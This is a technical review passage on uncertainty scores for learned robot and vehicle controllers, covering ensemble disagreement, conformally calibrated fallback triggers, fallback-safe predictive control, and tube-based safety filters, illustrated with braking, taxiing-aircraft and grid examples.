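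Networks can make the same errors because they were trained on the same data. Suppose half of all cars brake at 1 m/s² on ice and the other half at 3 m/s², and tests on dry roads don't reveal which kind a car is. Networks trained on records of many cars to predict braking on ice from dry-road tests will all learn to predict 2 m/s². They will agree, but be off by 1 m/s² for every car. The uncertainty about each car is epistemic because one test stop on ice would resolve it, though more dry stops would not.

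Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this happens whenever training leads every network to the same best average prediction. In an experiment with eight networks, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 in units of entropy, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Members drawn from the true posterior would have split into two groups, as if half predicted 1 and half predicted 3. Disagreement can also be too high. Young shows that in linear models with more weights than data points, it depends on the size of the random starting weights, and doubling that size quadruples the variance even though the data are the same.

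A second cause is shared structure. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published five-member model of a four-legged robot. The members share most of their layers and 89% of their parameters. Five fully separate networks halved the ratio of error to disagreement, though they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, which may account for part of the gain. Separate training doesn't always produce different errors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects, end up computing nearly the same function. They still agreed when the inputs shifted and their errors grew.

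The third cause is information that no member uses. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied three networks that use camera images to predict how a simulated robot will push a T-shaped block. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times normal, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. A harmless change in lighting raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

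To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images in the input with copies of the current one. This removed all evidence of how the block was moving, but the prediction error changed by less than 3%. Substituting earlier images from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The networks therefore use what is in the images but ignore the motion between them, which is what would reveal a slippery floor. The training data contained only one level of friction, so training did not require the networks to use motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not fix this. Their networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, but the original model ignored the motion too.

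### How well the scores work in robots

Jones and colleagues assume that the variance of their networks' commands grows with the prediction error. They tested a slightly different claim and found that the variance was higher in failed runs than in successful ones. They then searched for the rule that best separated the two groups, rating each rule by its F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The best rule raised an alarm when the variance was high in at least eight of the last nine or ten steps. It scored 0.90 for lifting, 0.91 for pick-and-place and 0.87 for insertion. The most sensitive rules scored 0.67, the score you would get by flagging every run if half of them failed.

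These results show that the score can separate good runs from bad ones under the conditions Jones and colleagues simulated. The improvement in success rates is weaker evidence, because even a switch that fired at random would help if the backup were good enough. Averaging the networks' commands also helped without any switch in the insertion task, where ten networks succeeded 55% of the time and a single network 21.3%. Safety violations fell from 62.3% with a single network to 22.7% with fifteen networks and the switch, but Jones and colleagues attribute the drop to the ensemble rather than the switch. In pick-and-place, however, five networks did no better than one until the researchers added the switch.

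Ataei and Dhiman compared several scores, first on a simple curve-fitting problem with noisy data and then on a simulated wheeled robot. In the curve-fitting problem, ensembles did poorly on familiar inputs because, with plenty of data, the members converge and their disagreement approaches zero even though the noise remains. A second network trained to predict the first network's squared errors did well on familiar inputs but underestimated the error on unfamiliar ones. DADEE adds the two estimates. Its ensemble is "anchored", meaning that training penalises each member for moving far from its own random reference weights, which helps keep the members different.

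The robot had to circle a couch without touching it or the walls, while learning how it responds to commands. Its controller kept a margin of c standard deviations from the safety limit, where c is zero for a required safety probability of 50% and 1.28 for 90%. The table gives the calibration error in the curve-fitting problem, where zero is perfect, and the share of near-limit steps on which the robot failed.

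| Method | Calibration error, familiar inputs | Calibration error, unfamiliar inputs | Failures at 50% | Failures at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Error-predicting network | 0.067 | 0.238 | 21.7% | 0.9% |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 | 4.4% | 0.3% |

A controller that ignored uncertainty failed at 24.2% of these steps. DADEE achieved most of its improvement over that figure at the 50% setting, where the margin is zero and the score doesn't affect the command. This improvement probably comes from averaging several networks, since the method that predicts the motion with only one network barely improved on 24.2%. The score accounts for the further drop in failures between the 50% and 90% settings, which was large for every method except dropout. DADEE and the anchored ensemble failed almost equally often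 at 90%, and the anchored ensemble failed less often at 60% and 70%. The experiment therefore supports using an ensemble but gives little evidence that the second network is worth adding.

Lütjens and colleagues developed an early uncertainty score that detects some unfamiliar situations and misses others. They trained several networks, with dropout, to predict the probability that each possible movement would hit a simulated pedestrian. The controller chose the movement with the lowest weighted sum of collision probability, variance and time to the goal. The total variance rose from 0.36 in familiar conditions to 0.82 when the researchers added sensor noise, and to 2.41 when they hid the pedestrian's position. In three of the four sensor tests, the robot had fewer collisions than one that ignored the variance, and in the fourth it had about as many.

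But the variance did not rise significantly when a robot trained among cooperative pedestrians met uncooperative ones. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the networks may have handled the new behaviour, or that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty. The variance responded to changes in the sensor data but not to changes in how people reacted to the robot. Khan and Šiljak found a similar pattern eight years later with much newer networks.

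### Tests under shifted conditions since 2025

Other recent results are mixed. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) tested ensembles that predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, in a simulated warming climate. As sea temperatures and winds moved away from the training data, disagreement between ensemble members reliably indicated the growing errors, while the members' noise estimates became less reliable. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), epistemic uncertainty rose more under shift with ensembles of separate networks than with dropout or a type of ensemble that needs less computation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than comparable non-Bayesian ones when the training set had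 at most 5,000 images.

In these studies, the shift was visible in the inputs. Khan and Šiljak argue that ensembles can detect this kind of shift, whereas a slippery floor changes the outcome while the inputs stay nearly the same. This difference explains much of the disagreement between studies, but not all, because the graph networks failed even when the inputs shifted.

Bayesian neural networks can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested several on data deliberately unlike their training data, and some were so overconfident that their predicted ranges almost never contained the right answer. A more exact posterior may not help either. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) describes whether approximate Bayesian averaging improves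 reliability under shift as unsettled. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) propose a prior that widens for inputs far from the training data. They report much better uncertainty estimates, but their method too depends on the shift being visible in the inputs.

A score can also rank errors correctly but get their size wrong. For the four-legged robot, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over predictions of up to 100 steps (1 would mean identical rankings). But only 4.6% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. The standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger at 100 steps, so no single correction factor works. One reason it is too small is that the published code feeds the average prediction back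 to every member, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33%. A trigger needs only the correct ranking, because the engineer can set its threshold on the score's own scale, but a controller that uses the standard deviation as a safety margin, like Ataei and Dhiman's, also needs the correct size.

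Disagreement can also become a less reliable guide to error when a model predicts many steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress camera images and then predict many steps without new images. When predictions started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the error in the simulated robot's position kept growing. The predictions had drifted back towards familiar situations that no longer matched reality. In Khan and Šiljak's model, disagreement kept growing, but its rank correlation with the error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. It is therefore safer to compute a fallback trigger's score from the latest measurements than from predictions many steps ahead.

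### Check a score before relying on it

These failures suggest the following check:

1. Set aside whole runs before training. Neighbouring steps of one run are so similar that a random split would put near-copies of the test data in the training set.
2. For every step of those runs, plot the actual error against the score and compute their rank correlation. Compare it with the correlation for signals that cost nothing, such as speed. Khan and Šiljak found that their score partly just followed how much the block was moving.
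3. If any part of the system uses the score as a distance, count how many errors fall within one and two standard deviations. The targets for a normal distribution are 68% and 95%.
4. Repeat the runs with one condition changed at a time, keeping the starting states and commands the same. Include changes to the plant that a camera barely shows, such as worn brakes or a heavier load, and harmless changes, such as different lighting.
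5. List the steps with large errors and low scores, and look for what they have in common.
6. Remove or swap the inputs that should reveal the changed condition. If the predictions stay almost the same, the networks are not using those inputs.

The deliberate changes are essential because data from familiar conditions can't show where the ensemble's members all make the same mistake. Young points out that a network can pass every calibration test while its ensemble's disagreement is near zero and the epistemic uncertainty is large. In the braking example, the errors would be about 0.07 m/s² for the dry stops and about 2 m/s² for the wet ones, but every stop would have the same score, so any threshold that flagged the wet stops would also flag the dry ones.

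The engineer could then add wet stops to the training data and a sensor that can tell a wet road from a dry one. The engineer could also monitor the difference between the predicted next state and the measured one. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, this difference doubled while disagreement fell. But it can be measured only after the plant has responded. At a tenth of full braking force, the model would predict a deceleration of 0.6 m/s² and the car would slow at 0.4 m/s², a gap too small to notice with a measurement error of 1 m/s². At full force the gap is 2 m/s², but by then the car may already be braking for the obstacle.

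## Set the threshold so that the miss rate is bounded

A trigger that checks its score ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it fires wrongly on one check in 10,000, it hands over control needlessly 3.6 times an hour. A higher threshold reduces these false alarms but misses more faults.

Suppose the score has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that its mean is 0 in ordinary operation and 3 at a fault. If the checks are independent, three possible thresholds give these results:

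| Threshold | Faults missed | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 5% | 3,100 |
| 2.50 | 31% | 220 |
| 3.72 | 76% | 3.6 |

None of these thresholds would be very useful in a car. In a real plant, high scores come in bursts, so there would be fewer but longer handovers. Only a better score improves both columns. For example, if the mean score at a fault were 6, the threshold of 3.72 would miss 1.1% of faults.

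A false alarm usually wastes some time, while a miss can destroy the plant, so it makes sense to fix the miss rate first and then see how many false alarms result. Jones et al. and Lee instead set their thresholds from ordinary runs, which controls the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. To bound the miss rate, an engineer needs scores recorded at actual faults.

### Rank a new fault among recorded ones

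Suppose the engineer has recorded the score at 20 past faults and sets the threshold at the lowest of the 20 scores. The trigger then misses the next fault only if its score is lower than all 20. If nothing distinguishes the new fault from the old ones, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is 1/21, or 4.8%. With n recorded faults and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the chance is at most k/(n + 1). Setting the threshold at the tenth lowest of 200 scores gives a bound of 10/201, or 5.0%.

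This method is a form of conformal prediction, and the condition that nothing distinguishes the new fault is called exchangeability. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) defines this to mean that the joint probability distribution of the old and new cases stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Twenty consecutive checks during a single skid are nearly the same measurement repeated, and the next skid may look quite different, so they don't meet it.

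The argument does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the score is. With a poor score, the miss rate is still bounded, but there are more false alarms, as in the wet-road example of the previous section.

### A planner that always has a way out

Detecting a fault helps little if the backup can no longer prevent a crash or needs the sensor that has just failed. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, therefore design the planner and the trigger together. They consider systems in which a neural network estimates part of the state from camera images. A fault is any time step at which the estimation error exceeds a tolerance the engineer chooses. After a fault, the backup may use only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as speed from wheel sensors.

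The first part of their design is a recovery set, which is a set of safe states that a simple rule always keeps the system in, using only the surviving measurements. A drone that has landed in a field with its rotors off is in such a set, since it no longer needs to detect obstacles. So is an aircraft standing on a runway with its brakes on. Unlike the recoverable sets of the Simplex architecture, this one requires a backup that works without full knowledge of the state.

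The second part is a planner that computes two plans at every step:

1. The main plan pursues the task, using the network's estimates.
2. The fallback plan uses only the surviving measurements. It must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without breaking a limit, for every allowed disturbance and every estimation error within the tolerance.
3. Both plans must start with the same command, which the plant carries out.
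4. If the trigger fires at the next step, the plant follows the rest of the fallback plan and then the recovery rule. Otherwise the planner starts again at step 1.

As in Mehmood and colleagues' design, the plant always has a checked plan in reserve. When a fault occurs, that plan dates from the last step when the estimate was still good. The planner can always find a new plan because the rest of the old one, extended by the recovery rule, is still valid at the next step. This holds as long as the estimation error stays within the tolerance until the trigger fires.

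In the braking example, suppose a camera measures the distance to the obstacle with a tolerance of 2 m. Standing still is the recovery set, and full braking doesn't need the camera. At 15 m/s the car may need 37.5 m to stop, it covers 1.5 m before the next check, and the obstacle may be 2 m closer than the estimate. The car can therefore hold its speed only while the estimated distance is at least 41 m, compared with 39 m for a perfect measurement. A tolerance of 10 m would raise this to 49 m. A tolerance of 0.2 m would add only 0.2 m to the 39 m, but many harmless errors would then count as faults and stop the car.

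Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on two simulated drone flights with a perfect trigger. In the first, a drone landing by camera lost its position estimate after 1.5 seconds. It crashed when using a planner without a fallback plan, but climbed away when using theirs. In the second, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. With their planner, it kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan that would end on the far side. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after the fault occurred, it had to crash-land on the road.

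### Calibrate on the first fault of each run

The proof's only remaining condition on the trigger is that it fire no later than the first fault. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the trigger for exactly that event.

1. Run the system many times in the new conditions, with an independent measurement of the true state.
2. In each run, find the first step at which the estimation error exceeds the tolerance, and record the score at that step. Runs without a fault contribute nothing.
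3. In service, rank each new score among the n recorded ones. Fire unless the new score falls within roughly the lowest share δ.

The steps of one run depend on each other, so the ranking argument doesn't apply to them. Separate runs are independent, so taking one score from each makes the scores exchangeable. One score per run is enough because the trigger can miss the first fault only if the score at that step is below the threshold, whatever the earlier scores were. If an earlier score activates the trigger, the plant stops sooner than necessary but safely.

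The calibration runs can also be safe. A reference instrument measures the true state, so a supervisor can hand over to the fallback plan at the step where the first fault occurs. The score is recorded, and the plant ends up in the recovery set.

Given that a fault occurs, the probability that the trigger misses it is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

The middle term allows for the limited number of recorded faults. To get 5% overall, the engineer sets δ to 5% minus 1/(n + 1). TV is the total variation distance between the first faults in calibration and those in service, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The planner keeps the plant safe unless the trigger misses a fault, so a whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV. (One sentence in the paper gives δ + 1/(n + 1) as the chance of a timely warning.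 The formula and its proof make clear that it bounds the chance of a miss.)

Suppose that all the calibration faults came from rain, but a tenth of the faults in service come from low sun, which leaves the score at its ordinary level. The last term, TV, is then 0.1, which raises a bound of 5% to 15%. The actual miss rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, which is close to the bound. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound TV tightly without further assumptions. The numerical guarantee therefore holds only if the conditions in service match those of the calibration runs, in which case TV is zero.

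The guarantee is cautious in another respect, because the proof treats every run as if it contained a fault. If only one run in three does, a 5% miss rate means the trigger misses a fault in at most 1.7% of runs.

### An aircraft on a wet runway

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole design in a photorealistic flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi along a runway at 5 m/s and stay within 6 m of the centre line. A network trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs in which rain began partway through and nothing intervened.

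The tolerance was 7° in heading and 1.3 m in position, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error roughly measures how unfamiliar an image is. The previous section used ensemble disagreement instead, but the calibration works the same way with any numeric score.

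The researchers recorded 100 runs for calibration. Each had a one-in-three chance of bad conditions, such as rain, snow, darkness or a blurred picture, which set in after 13 to 19 seconds. They then made 900 test runs with conditions drawn in the same way. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting. The false alarm rate, the share of runs in which the trigger fired but no fault ever occurred, was close to zero even with the risk set at 5%. With the risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the trigger stopped would have ended off the runway without it.

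A hundred runs contain far more than a hundred images, so comparing them with the 40,000 training images makes the method look somewhat more data-efficient than it is. But calibration clearly takes fewer resources than retraining the network for every kind of weather, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the size of the network. The good result is also due in large part to the score, because reconstruction error detects the changes that rain and snow make to the image. But Khan and Šiljak found that a slippery surface can leave the image almost unchanged.

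Once the aircraft has stopped, the design cannot give control back, even if the shower passes after a minute. Unlike in Simplex, each return would rely on the trigger to catch another fault, and the calibration covers only the first fault. If the trigger missed each fault independently with probability 5%, the chance of missing at least one of ten would be about 40%. But the faults in one run would not be independent, and Sinha and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

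### How many faults the bound needs

The trigger fires all the time unless the number of recorded faults exceeds 1/δ − 1, where δ is now the overall miss rate that the engineer will accept. The second column of the table gives the resulting minimum.

| Accepted miss rate | Recorded faults needed | Recorded faults for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
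| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

In the taxiing test, about a third of the 100 calibration runs had bad conditions, so there were probably no more than about 33 faults. That is enough to bound the miss rate at 3%, but not at 1%.

The third column is needed because the bound applies to the average miss rate over all the sets of faults the engineer might have recorded, and the miss rate for any particular set may be higher or lower. With 20 faults and the threshold at the lowest score, the true miss rate exceeds 10% if all 20 scores lie above the lowest tenth of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure that this particular threshold misses no more than 5% of faults needs 59 recorded faults.

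Recording more faults than the minimum is also worthwhile because it can reduce false alarms. With the minimum number, the threshold is the lowest recorded score, so one fault with an ordinary score can lower it to a level that the plant exceeds all day. With 200 faults and a 5% miss rate, the nine lowest scores can lie below the threshold.

A fault is an estimation error above the tolerance, and most faults do no harm when they occur, so even a system that should hardly ever have an accident can produce a thousand of them. In the braking example, the camera can misjudge a distance by 5 m while the obstacle is still 200 m away. If that happens in one encounter in a thousand, collecting 20 faults takes about 20,000 encounters and collecting 1,000 takes about a million.

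An engineer can shorten this in several ways, each of which puts some strain on exchangeability:

- A person can drive while the network runs in the background, and a second instrument checks its estimates. Nobody depends on the network, so its faults are harmless. But a human driver may bring the car into different situations from those the controller would reach.
- The engineer can look for bad conditions and test mostly in rain or at night. This is more legitimate than it may seem. The bound applies given that a fault occurs, so making faults more frequent doesn't invalidate it, provided the mix of faults stays the same. Ten rain faults for every snow fault in calibration should mean ten to one in service.
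- A simulator can produce faults that would be too dangerous to provoke on a road. The difference between simulated and real faults then goes into TV, where it is hard to measure.

### Artificial faults on a power grid

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* uses the third approach for an electricity-grid controller. Its calibration faults come from artificial stress scenarios, such as surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power and price spikes. A state counts as a fault if the learned controller, starting from it, does clearly worse than a reference controller in either running costs or violations of the grid's limits. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of these faults score below it, and an optimiser takes over when the score is above it.

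| Accepted share of missed calibration faults | Episodes that used the optimiser | Excess violation cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The excess violation cost is the amount by which the learned controller's violations exceed the reference controller's in the critical states. The handovers removed most of it. But at the 10% setting the optimiser ran in three out of four episodes, so the learned controller may not be worth having, as with Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot.

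The miss rate in service could exceed 10%. The threshold is a plain quantile of the calibration scores, without the conformal correction, though this matters little if there are many faults. The larger problem is that the study's other unfamiliar scenarios, which include falsified sensor readings and real household demand, differ in kind from the artificial stress used for calibration.

The study also shows why the engineer should calibrate on faults and not just on unfamiliar situations. Several standard novelty detectors recognised unfamiliar episodes about as well as the ensemble, but their scores were almost unrelated to how much harm followed, with average rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.11. The ensemble's score had correlations of 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the excess violation cost. A novelty detector with a well-placed threshold would therefore hand over control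 in many episodes that the learned controller could have managed, while some harmful episodes would score no higher than the rest.

### Calibrate the backup's own prospects

If the backup is itself a learned controller, there is doubt about whether it can still save the plant. Tabbara and colleagues calibrate that doubt directly. They use a learned value function V, which estimates how far from failure the plant will stay if the backup takes over now. A positive value means that the backup should succeed. Such estimates can be too optimistic, so the researchers correct them:

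1. Take one random state from each of many simulated runs.
2. Simulate the backup from that state, and measure how much V overestimated its actual margin.
3. Find the value q that these overestimates exceed only in a share α of the cases, again with the small correction for the number of cases.
4. In service, hand over to the backup as soon as V − q for the next state is no longer positive.

This needs a simulator that the researchers can trust but no recorded faults, since every simulated state gives a measurement. They used 10,000 states.

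In a simulated test of the method, a car had to overtake another with oncoming traffic. The main controller made no attempt to avoid either vehicle and violated a safety limit in 46% of 50 trials. With α at 6%, five separately trained value functions, each used alone, reduced this to 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%. An ensemble of all five achieved 4%. The ensemble had two violations and the best single member had one, which is too small a difference to separate them in 50 trials. The ensemble is useful because nobody had to know in advance which member was bad.

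The member with 22% had the largest correction q, so it handed over earliest. Tabbara and colleagues think the early handovers caused its violations. Its backup had trained mostly on states close to danger, and an early handover put it in states it had rarely seen. A more cautious threshold can therefore make a system with a learned backup less safe, although an early handover from a recoverable state can't do harm if the backup has been proved safe.

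The main controller stays in charge as long as any one of the ensemble's five corrected values is positive, so the handover depends only on the highest value. Each correction fails in up to 6% of cases, so the chance that at least one of the five fails could be as high as 30%. Calibrating each member separately therefore doesn't give the ensemble a 94% guarantee.

Even for a single member, the new threshold changes which states the car visits, so these states no longer match the calibration states. The researchers therefore test the finished system again. If it fails in k of N fresh runs, the next run is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over such tests. For 50 runs with two failures, this gives 94%. Reaching 99.9% would take 999 runs without failure. This is about the same as the number of recorded faults needed, but here uneventful runs count too.

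### Treat high doubt as a failure to avoid

A calibrated trigger acts only after uncertainty has risen. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) try to keep the robot from entering uncertain situations in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their robot predicts the effects of its actions with a world model, the kind of image-compressing network that Berger and colleagues studied. A value function learned inside this model estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure, and a learned backup controller takes over when the value gets too low.

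A world model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. In a toy example, a simulated car was about to drive into a hazard that the training data didn't include, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side. A value function trained on such predictions will rate the hazard as safe.

Seo and colleagues therefore count a predicted step as a failure if the doubt u about it exceeds a threshold ε. They replace the usual safety margin with the smaller of that margin and a constant times ε − u. The value function then also falls in states from which the robot can no longer avoid high doubt, so the main controller may act in fewer states and the backup takes over before the doubt is high.

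They want to catch situations that nobody has seen, so they have no recorded faults to set ε with and use ordinary runs instead. For each run, they find a score that all but a small share of the steps stay below. They then set ε so that this score is below ε in, say, 95% of new ordinary runs. This conformal guarantee bounds false alarms, but it doesn't bound how many dangerous situations score below ε.

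The threshold ε still matters a great deal. In a toy task with no failures in the training data, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones at the calibrated ε. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it classified correctly to 43%. Lowering ε by 0.3 increased that share to 96%, but reduced the share for safe states to 85%.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The researchers compared several filters from 1,000 starting positions. One measured uncertainty by the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Another used only the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement among the ensemble's members, which excludes noise.

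| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores doubt | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Avoids doubt, plain variance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |
| Avoids doubt, noise removed | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The filter that avoided uncertainty had a third fewer failures than one that ignored it. Using the plain variance reduced failures slightly further, but mainly by stopping the robot from finishing. The researchers also used a real robot arm playing the block game Jenga to replay 50 movement sequences that had each toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the filter that avoided uncertainty than with the one that ignored it.

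The robot still fails in a fifth of its attempts, which is far from certified safety, and Seo and colleagues say that they guarantee only one component, not the whole system. The world model, the value function and the backup are all learned, and any of them can be wrong. If every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, u stays low and the filter detects no boundary to avoid.

### Faults that the calibration runs did not contain

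The bound of Sinha and colleagues is the strongest of these guarantees, but it covers only the kind of fault it defines. In the braking example, that fault is an error in the camera's estimate of distance. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration below 3 m/s², the camera's estimate is still correct, so the trigger has no error to detect, and the fallback plan fails because it relies on braking. The planner needs correct limits on the disturbances and accurate surviving measurements, and no number of calibration runs with good brakes will reveal that the limits are wrong.

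The bound also applies only to the average miss rate over all runs. Suppose that 90% of faults happen in rain, where the trigger misses 1%, and 10% in snow, where it misses 41%. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%, or 5%, as the engineer specified. But an aircraft at an airport where it snows all winter would face the 41% miss rate all winter. The engineer would only see this in the calibration by looking at the snow runs separately.

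If the engineer knows the conditions in advance, setting a separate threshold for each one fixes the problem. Sinha and colleagues simulated seven kinds of disturbance, so a 5% bound for each would require at least 140 recorded faults in total instead of 20. The aircraft would also need a reliable way to tell which condition it is in without relying on the camera network, whose failure the trigger is supposed to detect. A weather report from the control tower would be enough to identify snow. But the engineer can't calibrate a threshold for a kind of fault that nobody has identified yet.

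## Build the doubt into the planner or the list of permitted actions

A threshold turns a gradual change in doubt into a sudden change of controller. Suppose the car in the braking example drives at the backup's 17.3 m/s until the standard deviation of its estimated deceleration falls to 0.5 m/s², then switches to a main controller that drives at 24.5 m/s, the speed that suits the average estimate. The switch happens after the third full-force test stop. The car speeds up by about 7 m/s at once, and the new speed is still too high half of the time.

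Alternatively, the doubt can enlarge the set of outcomes in which every plan must be safe. To stop within 50 m with 99% probability, the car plans with the 1% quantile of its posterior over braking deceleration, which the true deceleration exceeds with 99% probability. For a normal posterior with mean 6 m/s² and standard deviation s, this quantile is 6 − 2.33s, so the speed limit is √(100(6 − 2.33s)).

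| Test stops so far | Standard deviation s | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m/s² | 19.2 m/s |
| 1 | 0.71 m/s² | 20.9 m/s |
| 3 | 0.5 m/s² | 22.0 m/s |
| 10 | 0.3 m/s² | 23.0 m/s |
| 100 | 0.1 m/s² | 24.0 m/s |

The speed limit gradually becomes less conservative as data arrive. The table assumes the test stops average 6 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², after ten stops the mean falls to about 5.1 m/s² and the speed limit to about 21 m/s, still below the 22.4 m/s that these brakes allow.

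### Tubes and terminal sets

One formula is enough for a single stop, but most plants need a plan with many commands. Model predictive control, which Wabersich and Zeilinger combined with posterior sampling, plans such a sequence at every step and applies only the first command. A predictive safety filter uses the same kind of planner but leaves the task itself to another controller. The main controller proposes a command a, and the filter looks for a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} whose first command is as close to a as possible. The plan has to meet three requirements:

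- Every predicted state is within the safety limits.
- Every command is within what the motors can deliver.
- The last predicted state is in the terminal set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe for good.

If the proposed command can start such a plan, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes the command only as much as necessary, whereas a Simplex switch would replace it with the backup controller's command.

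When the plant's response is uncertain, the planner replaces the single predicted path with a tube, which is the set of all states the plant could be in at each future step. The requirements must hold for every state in the tube. Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s and plans to brake, and its deceleration is between 5.3 and 6.7 m/s² (the 1% and 99% quantiles at s = 0.3). It will have travelled 16.7 to 17.4 m after one second and 26.6 to 29.4 m after two, and it will stop after 29.9 to 37.7 m. The filter accepts the plan if the obstacle is more than 37.7 m away. At s = 1, the tube extends to 54 m.

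Tubes also widen because new disturbances arrive at every step. For one state variable, let r be the distance from the planned value to the edge of the tube, w the largest new disturbance and F the factor that multiplies an existing error in one step. The next r is then |F|r + w. If r starts at 0, with F = 1 and w = 0.1 m, the tube extends 1 m to each side after ten steps. To limit this growth, planners add to each command a correction proportional to the gap between the actual and planned states. If the correction halves the error at each step, F is 0.5 and r never exceeds 0.2 m. The planned commands must stay far enough inside the motors' limits to leave room for these corrections.

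### One tube for each network

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter, XMPSC, built from an ensemble of five small neural networks. The filter computes a separate tube from each network's predicted states and noise. A plan passes only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. Where the networks' predictions differ, the tubes spread apart and fewer plans pass. If the solver finds no plan that passes, the plant follows the rest of the last one that did, as in Mehmood and colleagues' design. The networks initially need only 8,000 steps of data from a simple safe controller, which is less than three minutes of driving a robot at 50 commands a second.

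In four simulated tasks, XMPSC usually caused far fewer safety violations than learning methods that only encourage safety. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, cut violations by about another factor of ten, and eliminated them for a pendulum. Without that model, violations never stopped entirely.

The safety argument depends on the real state always lying inside one of the tubes or between them, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption. If the five networks were independent draws from the posterior, the true deceleration would be lower than all their predictions one time in six, although each tube's allowance for noise would cover some of those cases. The solver adds to the risk through what researchers call model exploitation: it searches for any plan that passes, so it may find one that leads through states far from the data, where all five networks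 happen to predict a safe outcome.

### Plans that stay where the model is certain

Frauenknecht and colleagues designed their Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter, UPSi, to rule out such plans. It also uses an ensemble, but computes only one tube and confines it to regions where the members agree:

1. Split the variance. The filter averages the members' means, giving more weight to members that predict less noise, and takes the harmonic mean of their noise variances. The average squared distance of the members' means from the combined mean is the epistemic variance.
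2. Compute the certainty ratio, which is the noise variance divided by the sum of noise variance and epistemic variance, averaged over the state variables. It is close to 1 when the members agree and close to 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the noise.
3. Define the certain set as all pairs of state and command whose ratio is at least ξ, a number that the engineer chooses.
4. Compute the tube around the path that the combined mean predicts.
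5. Accept a plan only if its tube stays within the limits, ends in the terminal set and lies entirely inside the certain set.
6. After each episode, retrain the ensemble and enlarge the terminal set.

In the earlier example, five networks predict decelerations of 5.8, 6.1, 5.9, 6.2 and 6.0 m/s², each with a noise variance of 0.09. The epistemic variance is 0.02, so the ratio of noise variance to total variance is 0.09/0.11, or 0.82. This is high enough if ξ is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9, which would require an epistemic variance of at most a ninth of the noise variance, or 0.01.

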